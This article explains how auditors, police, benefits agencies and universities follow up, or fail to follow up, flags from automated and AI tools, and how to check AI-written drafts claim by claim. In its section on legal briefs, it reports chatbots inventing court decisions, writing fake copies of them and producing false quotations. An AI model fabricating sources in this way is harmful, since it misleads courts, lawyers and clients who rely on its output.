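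The PCAOB lets auditors investigate items as a group in some cases. In its example, an auditor finds that customers' payments differ from their invoices because exchange rates moved. If the contracts allow for this and the company has accounted for it correctly, it may be appropriate to deal with all the differences together. Grouping may not be appropriate when the items are unrelated.

Several people who commented on the draft asked whether auditors must test every flagged item or could take a sample. The PCAOB chose not to prescribe this and lets the auditor decide how much to do, provided the evidence is sufficient to meet the objective of the test. This is reasonable given how much audits vary, but it leaves a team with 1,000 flags and a small budget without guidance on the hardest part, which is deciding how much to test.

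Under paragraph .50, auditors who pick specific items to test should also determine whether there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items contain a material misstatement. If there is, they should do further work on those items too. In a US audit, this would apply to the low-scoring contracts in the FRC's example. The PCAOB describes the paragraph as a reminder of existing duties, so auditors who treated unflagged items as cleared were probably already breaking the rules.

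Commenters asked whether a tool that analyses everything and flags nothing provides enough evidence, and the PCAOB again declined to give a general answer. Its example is an auditor who uses a company's own data to match the quantities invoiced with the quantities shipped. Even if everything matches, the auditor may also need to examine a sample of documents from outside the company, such as customers' purchase orders, because a company that invented a sale could also invent the shipment.

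AS 1105 now also states that an auditor who uses one procedure for more than one purpose should achieve each objective. A tool might identify new suppliers, which helps the auditor assess risk, and also match every payment to an approved order and an invoice, which tests the payments. Even if the tool identifies new suppliers correctly, it may not have matched the payments properly.

The PCAOB says the amendments don't deal with matters specific to AI. But paragraph .49 covers every test of details, however the auditor selects the items, so in such a test it should apply to an AI tool's flags just as it does to a simple filter's.

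The amendments took effect for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For companies whose financial year is the calendar year, the first audits affected are those of the 2026 accounts, and auditors will finish most of them in early 2027. So it is too soon to know whether the new wording has improved how auditors follow up flags.

Another new paragraph, .10A of AS 1105, affects what counts as independent evidence. It covers information that a company received from outside and then gave to the auditor in electronic form, such as a file of customer orders. Because the company may have altered the file, the auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and must test either the information for changes or the company's controls over it. In 2025 the PCAOB issued a policy statement on implementing this paragraph, and it lists the statement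 alongside the amendments with the same effective date.

### Follow-up at 13 Dutch firms

The Dutch financial markets regulator, the Autoriteit Financiële Markten (AFM), looked at what auditors do with their tools' results in *12 Building blocks for controlled use of auditing tools* (2025). It visited 13 audit firms and examined how each had used tools in two audit files. Two of the firms had a licence to audit "public-interest entities", which include listed companies and banks.

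The AFM concluded that firms could improve how they followed up results. At several firms, auditors had used tools to compare movements of goods with bank transactions, to confirm that revenue was real and belonged to the right year. The tools showed large outliers that needed investigation by the auditors' own threshold, but the auditors didn't investigate all the material ones. They also didn't reconsider how risky the affected accounts were, or whether similar outliers might add up to a material misstatement. They recorded some outliers in a test sheet but never checked external delivery notes to see whether the goods had shipped.

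These auditors had good tools and a sensible threshold, and they had started to document the exceptions. But a reader of the test sheet could easily think the listed outliers had been resolved.

In a better file, on a company's costs, the tool's analysis differed from what the auditors had expected, so they compared the data with external sources. They also considered whether their expectation had been precise enough to provide useful evidence, and recorded their answer. This matters because a vague expectation can produce both false alarms and false comfort. At several firms, the audit plan already set out how exceptions from a tool would affect the other procedures, which makes it harder to dismiss an awkward result later. The AFM also saw files that recorded the tool's settings, assumptions and version.

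Three of the AFM's twelve "building blocks" apply only to general-purpose and generative AI. One covers deploying these tools safely, and the other two are directly relevant to following up on their output.

One of these is that results must be verifiable or replicable. The AFM's bad example is a tool that gives an answer without pointing to any source document. In its good example, the tool shows a snippet of the source beside the extracted information, so the auditor can compare them. Where exact verification isn't feasible, the AFM accepts that a firm might instead show that a well-tested model gives the same result each time, within an acceptable margin. This is a weaker safeguard, because a model that misreads the same kind of contract every time will also produce consistent results. A firm that relies on replication therefore needs to test the model against known answers first.

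The external auditor remains responsible for what the tool produces. The AFM found that it wasn't always clear where auditors had used generative AI in an audit, and a reviewer can't take proper responsibility for output without knowing that it came from a model. It also saw cases of what it calls a "halo effect", where an AI conclusion was so convincing that the auditor put it straight into the file. In better cases, auditors assessed fraud risks themselves before asking a tool what they had missed. Some tools also made the auditor validate each result before moving on. That can help, though auditors may start clicking the button out of habit, and the AFM's better examples also required supporting evidence where necessary.

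The AFM calls its study exploratory and doesn't report how many files had each problem. Most of the tools were probably ordinary data analysis, since the six Dutch firms licensed to audit public-interest entities told the AFM that only 12% of the tools they planned to use in 2025 included AI. The failure to follow up on outliers therefore predates generative AI, and better models won't fix it.

### The arithmetic of 1,079 flags

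Auditors leave flags unresolved partly because there are so many and most are false. Even a good tool can produce mostly false flags. If a ledger has 100,000 entries, of which 100 are wrong, and the tool flags 80 of the wrong entries and only 1% of the others, it raises 1,079 flags, of which 999 are false.

| | Wrong | In order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
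| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 flags, or 7.4%, mark real errors. The tool rarely flags a sound entry, but there are so many sound entries that false flags far outnumber real ones. It still narrows the search a great deal, because a flagged entry is about 74 times as likely to be wrong as one picked at random from the ledger.

At 15 minutes each, the flags take about 270 hours to investigate, and 15 minutes is optimistic if the auditor has to write to a carrier. If reviewers confirm 90% of the real errors that were flagged, they find 72, or one for about every 3¾ hours of work. The other 28 errors get through because the tool never flagged 20 of them and the reviewers wrongly cleared 8.

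A firm that looked only at its flagged items would calculate a catch rate of 90%, but the rate for the whole ledger is 72%. Perfect review of the flagged items would catch only eight more errors. The 20 unflagged errors are harder to find because only about one unflagged entry in 5,000 is wrong, so a random sample of 60 would have a 1.2% chance of including any of them. The auditor's best chance of finding them is to trace the causes of confirmed errors, since some of the unflagged errors may share those causes.

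Investigating flags can be worthwhile even when 93% of them are false. Each check has about a 6.7% chance of finding an error, so if it takes 15 minutes of staff time costing £20, it pays for itself on average whenever an undetected error would cost more than about £300. Many audit errors would easily cost more than that.

The team may not have 270 hours, though. Li expects auditors to have to prioritise because their budgets won't let them investigate every anomaly. In *The effects of person-specific, task, and environmental factors on digital transformation and innovation in auditing*, Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko (2022) leave open whether auditors examine every anomaly or take a sample, and note that either approach could affect the quality of auditors' judgements.

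Investigating only a sample of the flags saves time but misses most of the errors. If the team investigated a random quarter of them, it would spend about 67 hours and find 18 errors. Around 60 real errors would remain among the flags it had not investigated. The team could use the sample to estimate roughly how many errors remained, but it would then have to do something about them.

Grouping usually works better when many false flags have the same cause. Suppose 600 of the 1,079 come from exchange-rate differences. An auditor who confirms that the company accounts for these differences correctly might then check only 40 of the 600 individually, reducing the total to investigate from 1,079 entries to 519. That takes about 130 hours, plus the time to establish the cause. However, a real error that also involves a foreign currency could be missed because it was grouped with the false flags.

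The firm could also make the tool stricter. Suppose a new setting flags 70 of the wrong entries instead of 80, but only 0.5% of the sound ones. The team now has about 570 flags to review, which takes 142 hours. If reviewers confirm 90% of the real errors flagged, they find 63 instead of 72. The team misses nine more errors but saves almost half the time, assuming that people work as carefully through 1,079 flags as through 570. If reviewers tired on the longer list and confirmed fewer than about 79% of the real errors in it, the team would find more errors with the stricter setting, and in less time.

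### How auditors respond to flags

Experiments with working auditors suggest that their willingness to follow up a warning sign varies, partly for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (2023), Li, Brazel and colleagues gave a case about an invented client to 173 auditors in the Netherlands, who averaged 4.5 years of experience. The auditors had to estimate what a division's sales should have been, compare that with the recorded figure and decide whether they needed to do more testing.

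Most of the data, including the company's budgets and industry trends, supported its reported growth in sales. But non-financial measures, such as the number of customers, had fallen sharply. A company that reports higher sales while losing customers and staff may be inventing sales, and earlier research had found this pattern at companies that committed fraud. The participants also knew that the work was about to go over budget and that a filing deadline was near.

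Most participants saw the same five charts of this data, but the experimenters varied who they believed had made them. One group took part in developing the charts by writing down how they would do it, reading about the hours they had supposedly spent and making one of the charts. Another group was told that a colleague called Sam had made them all. Others also received a memo in which Sam described the work. A final group had the data but no charts.

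| Group | Wanted more testing | Pursued the warning sign itself |
|---|---|---|
| Helped to develop the charts | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited the charts | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited them with a memo | 34% | 47% |

Participants counted as pursuing the warning sign if they would test it, ask the client's management about it or tell their own manager. Asking management is only a start, but auditors who would do none of the three were effectively ignoring the sign.

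Inheriting the charts had its clearest effect on whether people wanted more testing, cutting the share who did by about half. The gap in pursuing the warning sign itself, 37% against 21%, was only marginally significant. The memo raised the share who pursued it from 21% to 47%, but its effect on wanting more testing was too small to distinguish from chance.

NC State's press release about the published version, *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025), presents the figures for wanting more testing as if they also showed who raised the matter, and calls the rise from 26% to 34% substantial. The case for the memo is stronger than those figures indicate, but it depends on the measure of who raised the matter.

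The groups did not differ significantly in how often they noticed the warning sign, but people who had inherited the charts did less about it, so making a flag more prominent might not help. Li and colleagues attribute the difference in follow-up to psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own. Those who had helped to develop the charts rated this feeling at 4.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.6 for those who had inherited them. The explanation is plausible, though the difference in ratings is modest.

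In the group without charts, 53% pursued the warning sign, compared with 21% of those who inherited charts. Looking through the raw data took them an average of 759 seconds, compared with 535 for the group that had helped to develop the charts. Analytics may therefore save time without making auditors less sceptical, but simply giving them someone else's analysis seems to be a poor way to do that.

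The experiment used charts, and only 69 people took part in the comparison between developing and inheriting them. The participants who "developed" charts also spent much less time on it than real development would take. Still, Li and colleagues expect auditors to inherit most AI tools from central teams, and people would probably not feel more ownership of a model they had never seen anyone build than of an inherited chart. A short note on how the tool works and how the firm tested it takes little effort, so firms may as well provide one.

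Frequent false alarms also made practising auditors less sceptical in an experiment with an analytic tool, reported in *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions* (Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues, 2020). Consistently rewarding auditors for scepticism improved it significantly overall, but not when the false positive rate was high. A firm with a badly calibrated tool therefore can't count on bonuses or praise to make people take the tool's flags seriously.

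This is partly rational, because a flag that is less likely to be real is worth less time. But the invented ledger shows how an auditor can take it too far. Someone who has cleared 12 flags in a row may feel that the tool is useless, even though a run of 12 false flags would happen about 40% of the time if 7.4% of flags are real.

The way firms judge their staff makes this worse. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer, 2019) repeated an earlier study of how auditors evaluate their staff. When staff showed appropriate scepticism, evaluators rewarded those who found a misstatement but penalised those who found nothing. The paper also tested a way to reduce this bias, but it failed. In the ledger example, 999 of the 1,079 investigations will find nothing wrong, however well the auditor does them.

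Investigating a flag can also put an audit over budget, delay other work and strain relations with the client. NC State (2021) describes three further experiments, the first with 112 auditors, on whether it helps to reward scepticism that causes such problems but finds no error. Rewards sometimes made auditors more likely to follow up red flags and sometimes backfired. A related study described by NC State found that supervisors who reward appropriate scepticism tended to be people who could suspend judgement and people who had received such rewards themselves.

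Firms can change when supervisors assess the work more easily than they can change supervisors' temperaments. A supervisor could review an investigation after the auditor has written down the possible explanations and chosen which evidence to gather, but before anyone knows what it shows.

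## What happened when flags were treated as findings

If an auditor dismisses a flag too early, an error may stay in the accounts. When a flag names a person, accepting it too early is usually the worse mistake, because someone innocent can lose money or go to jail. Benefits agencies, police departments and universities have made this mistake, often despite a rule or warning that the output needed corroboration.

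In some cases nobody checked the flag. In others, someone checked it without independent evidence, or the organisation left the accused to prove the tool wrong. All three happened at Michigan's unemployment agency.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to catch people who claimed benefits dishonestly. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* explains how it worked. When MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claim and an employer's records, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper. If they didn't reply, MiDAS recorded a finding of intentional fraud. It did the same if they chose certain answers, even if they said any mistake was unintentional.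 The program had no means of assessing intent. It then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and if people didn't pay, it tried to collect from their tax refunds and wages.

Many of the discrepancies arose because the agency assumed that people earned their wages evenly across a quarter. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) gives the example of Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before his employer laid him off in early February. The agency divided that sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had earned $723.62 every week, including the weeks when he was out of work and claiming benefits. A weekly breakdown from his employer would have shown which weeks he was paid for.

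The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed fixed rules that the agency had written, so anyone who read the averaging rule could have predicted the error. Face-recognition programs and language models learn from data, and their mistakes are much harder to predict or trace to a cause. We can therefore learn little about current AI from MiDAS's error rates. The agency's use of the output is more relevant, because people can skip checking the output of any kind of tool.

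Federal rules required states to verify computer matches independently and hear from the claimant before deciding anything, according to the US Department of Labor's 2015 letter, *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention*. Staff had to make any finding of fraud, because that means judging credibility and intent. The department issued the letter after Michigan had switched off the automatic findings, but it presented the duties as existing law, and some of them came from a 1988 statute on computer matching. A consultant to the Michigan agency had suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions and that an examiner review each one. Instead, most cases ran from start to finish without human review, and the agency laid off hundreds of employees who used to investigate fraud.

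### How much difference the staff made

The agency later reviewed all 62,784 unappealed fraud penalties from the period. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results separately for cases with and without staff involvement.

| Who made the original fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
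| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, with an investigator's review or further action | 22,589 | 44% |

This comes to about 34,000 reversals in the first group and 10,000 in the second. (The 93% figure that also circulates comes from an earlier, partial review.) The error rate was about half as high when a person was involved. That involvement may explain part of the difference, but the agency didn't choose at random which cases went to an investigator, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Even with a person involved, 44% of the fraud findings were wrong, which makes the process a weak safeguard.

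The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain why the staff did so badly. By then the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged quarterly wages. The staff had started from the same bad number as the computer, and they could also use the same decision rules. Another 15% of the reversals happened because reviewers learned something new by contacting the claimant, which the agency could have done before making an accusation.

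Patti Jo Cahoo's case shows how little an examiner might do before the agency found fraud. In May 2014, an examiner looked at her file and opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She had stopped claiming benefits the year before and says she never saw it. Because she hadn't replied, the agency found a year later that she had committed fraud. It demanded $7,095 back, plus a penalty of $28,380. In another case, the agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings, but the system's log marked each step as "batch", meaning automatic, and the steps had taken place seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

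According to the agency, most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't due but hadn't intended to defraud anyone. In those cases, MiDAS had correctly flagged a problem with the payment, but the agency was wrong to call it fraud.

### How Michigan's failure came to light

The people MiDAS accused exposed the problem. In *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, Charette describes how lawyers noticed a surge in appeals and saw one accusation after another fail. Agency staff told the director that the system was finding fraud too often. An agency lawyer also testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules but that nobody had acted on his advice, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

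The agency turned off the automatic findings in August 2015. The next month, a federal official wrote to the director that an automated system may not determine fraud. The director replied that her staff had searched the manuals and found no such limit. By then MiDAS had run for almost two years, and the rule had protected nobody because the agency read it so differently. Michigan later outlawed fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

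The agency had safeguards, but they only worked if the accused person started them. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, a 2023 ruling published by FindLaw, an appeals court noted that the four remaining plaintiffs had each received notices, 30 days to object and access to several levels of appeal before they lost any money. It held that the two supervisors still in the case were immune from the claims. However, Undark reports that many people never received the messages, and that in one month of 2014 about 90% of more than 260,000 calls to the agency went unanswered.

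### Police matches and the "investigative lead" rule

A face-recognition program compares a picture of an unknown person with a database, such as mug shots, and returns the most similar faces. Many police departments have a rule that a match is only an investigative lead, so officers must find other evidence before they arrest anyone.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) tested this against police records. Its reporters identified 75 departments that used the technology, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Records from 23 departments were detailed enough to show whether officers had corroborated their matches. Fifteen of those departments had arrested people without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. The Post also counted eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a match.

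Officers took part in all of these arrests, and they often did something they regarded as a check. Some compared the two faces themselves, while others showed the picture to a witness in a photo line-up. Neither check is independent of the program, which picks out a face because it resembles the suspect's, so an officer or witness who agrees that the faces look alike has learned almost nothing new. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, says that tainted line-ups have contributed to at least seven wrongful arrests.

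Christopher Gatlin's arrest shows how a check of this kind can satisfy a rule in form only. Two men had attacked a security guard near St. Louis, and a detective ran a blurry image of one of them, hooded and partly masked, through the software. The city's policy described the results as "nonscientific" and said they should not be the sole basis for any decision. So officers showed the guard a line-up, although a brain injury from the attack had left him with almost no memory of it. The guard put Gatlin's photo on the discard pile and pointed to another man. An officer then urged him to picture the men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin.

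The police now had a match and a witness, and Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. The case collapsed after his public defender challenged it and a judge watched the video of the line-up. When asked in court, the lead detective said this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

In other cases, officers ignored good evidence that the match was wrong. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. In Reno, Nevada, a casino's system matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Killinger was carrying several forms of identification in a different name, including a valid driver's licence. The officer suspected him of conspiring with someone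 at the state's vehicle department, and the officer's sergeant told him to make the arrest so they could check Killinger's fingerprints. Reno had no written policy on such matches. The officer later testified that the arrest needed corroboration and there was none.

### When the match is right

Miami police were looking for someone who had cashed a fraudulent $36,000 cheque, but the bank mistakenly sent them footage of Jason Vernau, a customer who had cashed a genuine $1,500 cheque the same day. The program identified Vernau correctly, so better software would not have helped him. He spent three days in custody. According to his lawyer, the police never checked the time of the transaction or his bank accounts.

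Something similar happened in a Florida sting operation against people who approach children online. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Florida Trib, 2026) describes the case of a supermarket assistant manager it calls Nick. A stranger had taken photos of Nick from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer. The software identified Nick as the man in the photos, but the police needed to know who had sent them. A judge approved the warrant and prosecutors took up the case. The case cost Nick's family $45,000, and for a time he had to live apart from his children.

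This is the same kind of mistake as taking a correct summary of lease clauses for a summary of whole contracts.

Police can use face recognition matches well. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators used face recognition but also collected phone-location data, social media posts and other evidence. The Post says the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions.

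### Arrests since the Post's investigation

By September 2026, the count of known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the US had risen from eight to at least 16, according to an expert quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?*. Some of the additions are older arrests that became public only later. Robert Dillon was arrested in August 2024 but didn't sue until June 2026. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) reports that a database had listed him as a 93% match for a man who tried to lure a child from a restaurant 300 miles from his home. An employee then picked him from a line-up. However, an employee had also described the suspect as a regular customer, and a search of licence-plate cameras found no sign of Dillon's car nearby. His lawsuit points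 out that if the real suspect isn't in the database, every face the program returns is wrong, however high the score.

Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail in 2025 over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports her claim that a Fargo detective relied solely on a facial recognition match. The city has acknowledged errors in the investigation. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, whose policy forbids relying only on a match, reportedly saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nobody had corroborated it.

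The police department in Florence, Kentucky, barred officers from making an arrest based on a match without further investigation, but according to a lawsuit, a detective broke that rule. The Post found that the town's officers had arrested people on uncorroborated matches in four cases, and the local prosecutor defended letting them use their judgement. In January 2025, the month that investigation appeared, police in Florida arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on a warrant from Florence over a suspect cheque. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska at the time.

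In his sworn complaint, the detective had written only that he found Osorio's photo using "investigative tools". Wording like this helps explain why the rule is so easy to break, because a judge or defence lawyer who doesn't know that the identification began with software has no reason to ask for corroboration. The Post found that only seven states had a law explicitly requiring the authorities to disclose their use of the technology.

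In November 2026, the federal judge in Osorio's lawsuit ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects officials from such claims. The case hasn't gone to trial, but the ruling suggests that officers who skip the required check could now be personally liable.

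These cases don't show how often police get a match wrong. The arrests became public because they failed, and only when the accused had a persistent lawyer, a solid alibi or a reporter's attention. Nobody knows how many searches police run. An uncorroborated match can also be correct, and one of the people arrested in the four Florence cases pleaded guilty. Fifteen of 23 is a share of departments with usable records, so it can't be converted into a share of arrests. Michigan's agency took the unusual step of reviewing all the unappealed cases, but only after the system had become a scandal, so Michigan's 85% is no guide to fraud systems in general.

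### Universities and AI-writing detectors

AI-writing detectors estimate how much of a student's essay a language model wrote. Australian Catholic University (ACU) used one made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-detection company. Turnitin warned that the tool "may not always be accurate" and that universities shouldn't punish students based on its results alone.

Bergin (2025) reported for Australia's ABC News that ACU had accused about 6,000 students of misconduct in 2024 and that many of them had done nothing wrong. Y94 (2025), summarising the ABC report, says that about 90% of the cases involved AI. NDTV says that the university's case rested on a single AI-generated report and that students had to prove their innocence. Investigators asked them for extensive documentation of their work.

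Some headlines wrongly described the 6,000 cases as 6,000 false accusations. ACU called the figures "substantially overstated" and said it had dismissed around a quarter of referrals after investigation. If the 6,000 figure were accurate, that would be about 1,500 dismissals. The dismissal rate isn't the error rate, because an innocent student who kept no drafts may be unable to prove their innocence, and a guilty student may be cleared for lack of evidence.

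When the burden of proof shifts to the student, the investigation tests only whether the student keeps good records, not whether the flag was right. The harm also starts before anyone reaches a conclusion. One nursing student had "results withheld" on her transcript for six months while she was applying for her first job. ACU dropped the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective.

Many flags may well be correct. In *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, Jha (2026) reports that Turnitin found some AI use in 53.6% of recent Australian submissions, though the company used its own detector, and using AI isn't always against the rules. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* gives a false positive rate of 0.7% for human-written documents, based on papers from before 2019.

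Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 essays are AI-written, the rest are written entirely by humans, and the detector catches 90% of the AI-written ones. It will raise 9,000 correct flags and 630 false ones, so about 93% of its flags will be right, whereas 93% were wrong in the invented ledger. A misconduct panel would probably find this detector very convincing, and after 20 guilty students in a row it might stop examining the next case carefully. But 630 students would still be falsely accused, and their flags would look the same as the correct ones.

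Melbourne does have a written rule. The university told Farrago, its student magazine, that a Turnitin report alone is not enough to support an allegation and that staff must consider additional evidence. Students, tutors and student advocates told the magazine that the distinction between a flag and evidence is often unclear in practice. That could happen because it is hard to find a document that proves who wrote an essay. A tutor who sees the score, rereads the essay and decides that it sounds like a machine may sincerely count that impression as additional evidence.

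## Checking AI-written drafts, summaries and citations

A flag concerns one item, such as an invoice or a photograph, and a reviewer can often check it against one or two documents. But an AI-written draft may contain 80 claims. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the draft has a 55% chance of containing at least one error. A reader who checks ten of the claims has a 90% chance of finding no errors.

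Omissions are harder still, because no link leads to a clause that the model left out.

### Checking a draft claim by claim

The procedure is much the same for a legal brief, a consultant's report or an audit memo.

1. **Split the draft into claims.** Take the sentence "Revenue rose 12% to £56 million because the company won two contracts, which it expects to renew." It contains the revenue figure, the growth rate, the cause and the expectation. A single footnote to the accounts might support only the revenue figure.
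2. **Open each source.** This means the judgment, contract or article itself, from a library or database, not an AI description of it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his public database of such incidents, records that when the court challenged them they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.
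3. **Confirm that the source supports the claim.** Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives a breakdown of 3,609 errors in court filings. Invented cases made up 53%, misdescriptions of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Someone who only checked that each case existed would miss the misdescriptions and many of the false quotations.
4. **Confirm that it still holds.** A higher court may have overruled the decision, or the company may have amended the contract. The quotation can be accurate and the claim out of date.
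5. **Recompute the figures.** If last year's revenue was £50 million, growth was 12%. If the accounts show £52 million, it was 7.7%.
6. **Read the original for what the draft leaves out.** It helps to list what the document ought to cover before looking at the summary. Afterwards, the summary's own headings will seem like the natural ones.

Someone who checks only that a source exists can miss the worst errors. In January 2026, the defendants in a Delaware lawsuit pointed out that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal principles. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and he filed a corrected version the next day. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the judge found that the lawyer had only deleted the quotation marks and had kept the false descriptions of the cases. For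 example, the brief cited a real case for a principle about the financial stakes of company fiduciaries, but the case was about using corporate funds for personal benefit.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In November the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

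For a brief with 60 citations, confirming that each case exists might take two hours, at two minutes per case. Reading enough of each case to see whether it supports the claim might take ten hours, at ten minutes per case. A firm can automate the lookup and should do it for every citation. For internal work, it can then concentrate the reading on claims that would change the conclusion if they were wrong. But courts expect lawyers filing a brief to have read everything they cite.

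### Three correct citations and a misleading summary

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company can pay its debts over the next year, and asks a model to summarise its loan agreement and a letter from its bank. The model returns three sentences, each with a link:

- The company has a £20 million loan facility that runs until June 2028 (agreement, clause 2).
- It had borrowed £12 million of this at 31 December 2025 (bank's letter, page 1).
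- It was within the loan's debt limit on that date (bank's letter, page 2).

The auditor opens all three links and everything is correct. The company seems to have £8 million to spare and more than two years to repay.

The debt limit is in clause 14, which the summary doesn't cite. At 31 December, the company's debt may not exceed 3.5 times its annual earnings, but from 31 March the limit falls to 2.5 times. The company earns £4 million a year and owes £12 million, so its debt is 3 times earnings, which is within the December limit but over the March one. Unless the company repays £2 million by 31 March or earns more, the bank can demand the whole £12 million.

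Clicking the links would not reveal this, because all three work. The auditor would find it by reading clause 14, or by deciding before opening the summary that the main question was what could make the bank ask for its money back. The auditor could also ask the model that question, and it would probably find the clause, but this only works for questions somebody thinks to ask. When completeness matters, somebody usually has to read the document, as the FRC's imaginary firm decided about its board minutes.

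Models have often dropped this kind of qualification. Wilkins's *AI Chatbots Are Becoming Even Worse At Summarizing Data* describes a study in which ten chatbots produced nearly 5,000 summaries of scientific research, often leaving out details that limited the conclusions. Those chatbots are now old, so their error rates are out of date, but a much better model can still leave out a detail the reader needs if nobody has told it what the summary is for.

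### Links, extracts and highlights

Many tools link each statement to a source. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how sources and explanations affected 308 people who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Some of Theta's answers were wrong. Answers came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong, although they were more careful when an explanation contradicted itself.

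Links help only people who click them, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely clicked. The linked page may also not support the statement. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a paper on accuracy indicators for chatbots, describes research in which checking the sources helped people judge when to rely on an answer, though they still relied on some wrong answers.

Showing the relevant source passage beside a claim saves the reader from having to search for it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues had people check details that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, after replacing about 30% of the details with wrong ones. Some people had the full articles, others had the three most relevant paragraphs for each detail, and others had an AI explanation of why the detail was right. People with the paragraphs worked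 faster than those with the full articles and were about as accurate. The explanations also saved time, but people who had them caught fewer errors.

This comparison somewhat understates the value of explanations, because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. (Sometimes it explained why the answer was wrong instead.) It may also overstate the value of extracts, because the task was to judge details already on the page, not to notice missing ones, and the software picked paragraphs that resembled the answer. In the loan example, such software would probably pick the page of the bank's letter confirming that the company was within its limit, which is true but irrelevant. Irons and colleagues suggest giving people the full source for more complex checks, and cite an earlier study in which people using extracts missed more of the key information.

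Highlighting the facts behind an AI answer can help people check it faster without making them good at finding errors. In an experiment in *HoT* (2025), people checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions about 15 seconds faster with highlights than without. With highlights, they recognized about 84% of the correct answers as correct but only about 55% of the wrong ones as wrong, which is little better than guessing.

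Splitting the summary into claims for the reader is more promising. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes a tool that does this, shows the evidence for each claim and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence. In a user study, people verified summaries faster and more accurately with the tool's layouts than with a plainer display that also gave access to the sources. A model assigns the labels, so the reader still has to check them against the evidence.

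Studies of aids for checking AI summaries don't always measure whether people find errors. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites research in which highlighted source text reduced legal experts' editing time and increased their trust. These results don't show whether the experts found more errors, and people who trust a summary more may check it less.

### A second model as reviewer

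Checking a draft with another AI model is inexpensive, but the model can miss invented citations. *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, who put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. The court found that 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist.

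The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a Louisiana lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented.
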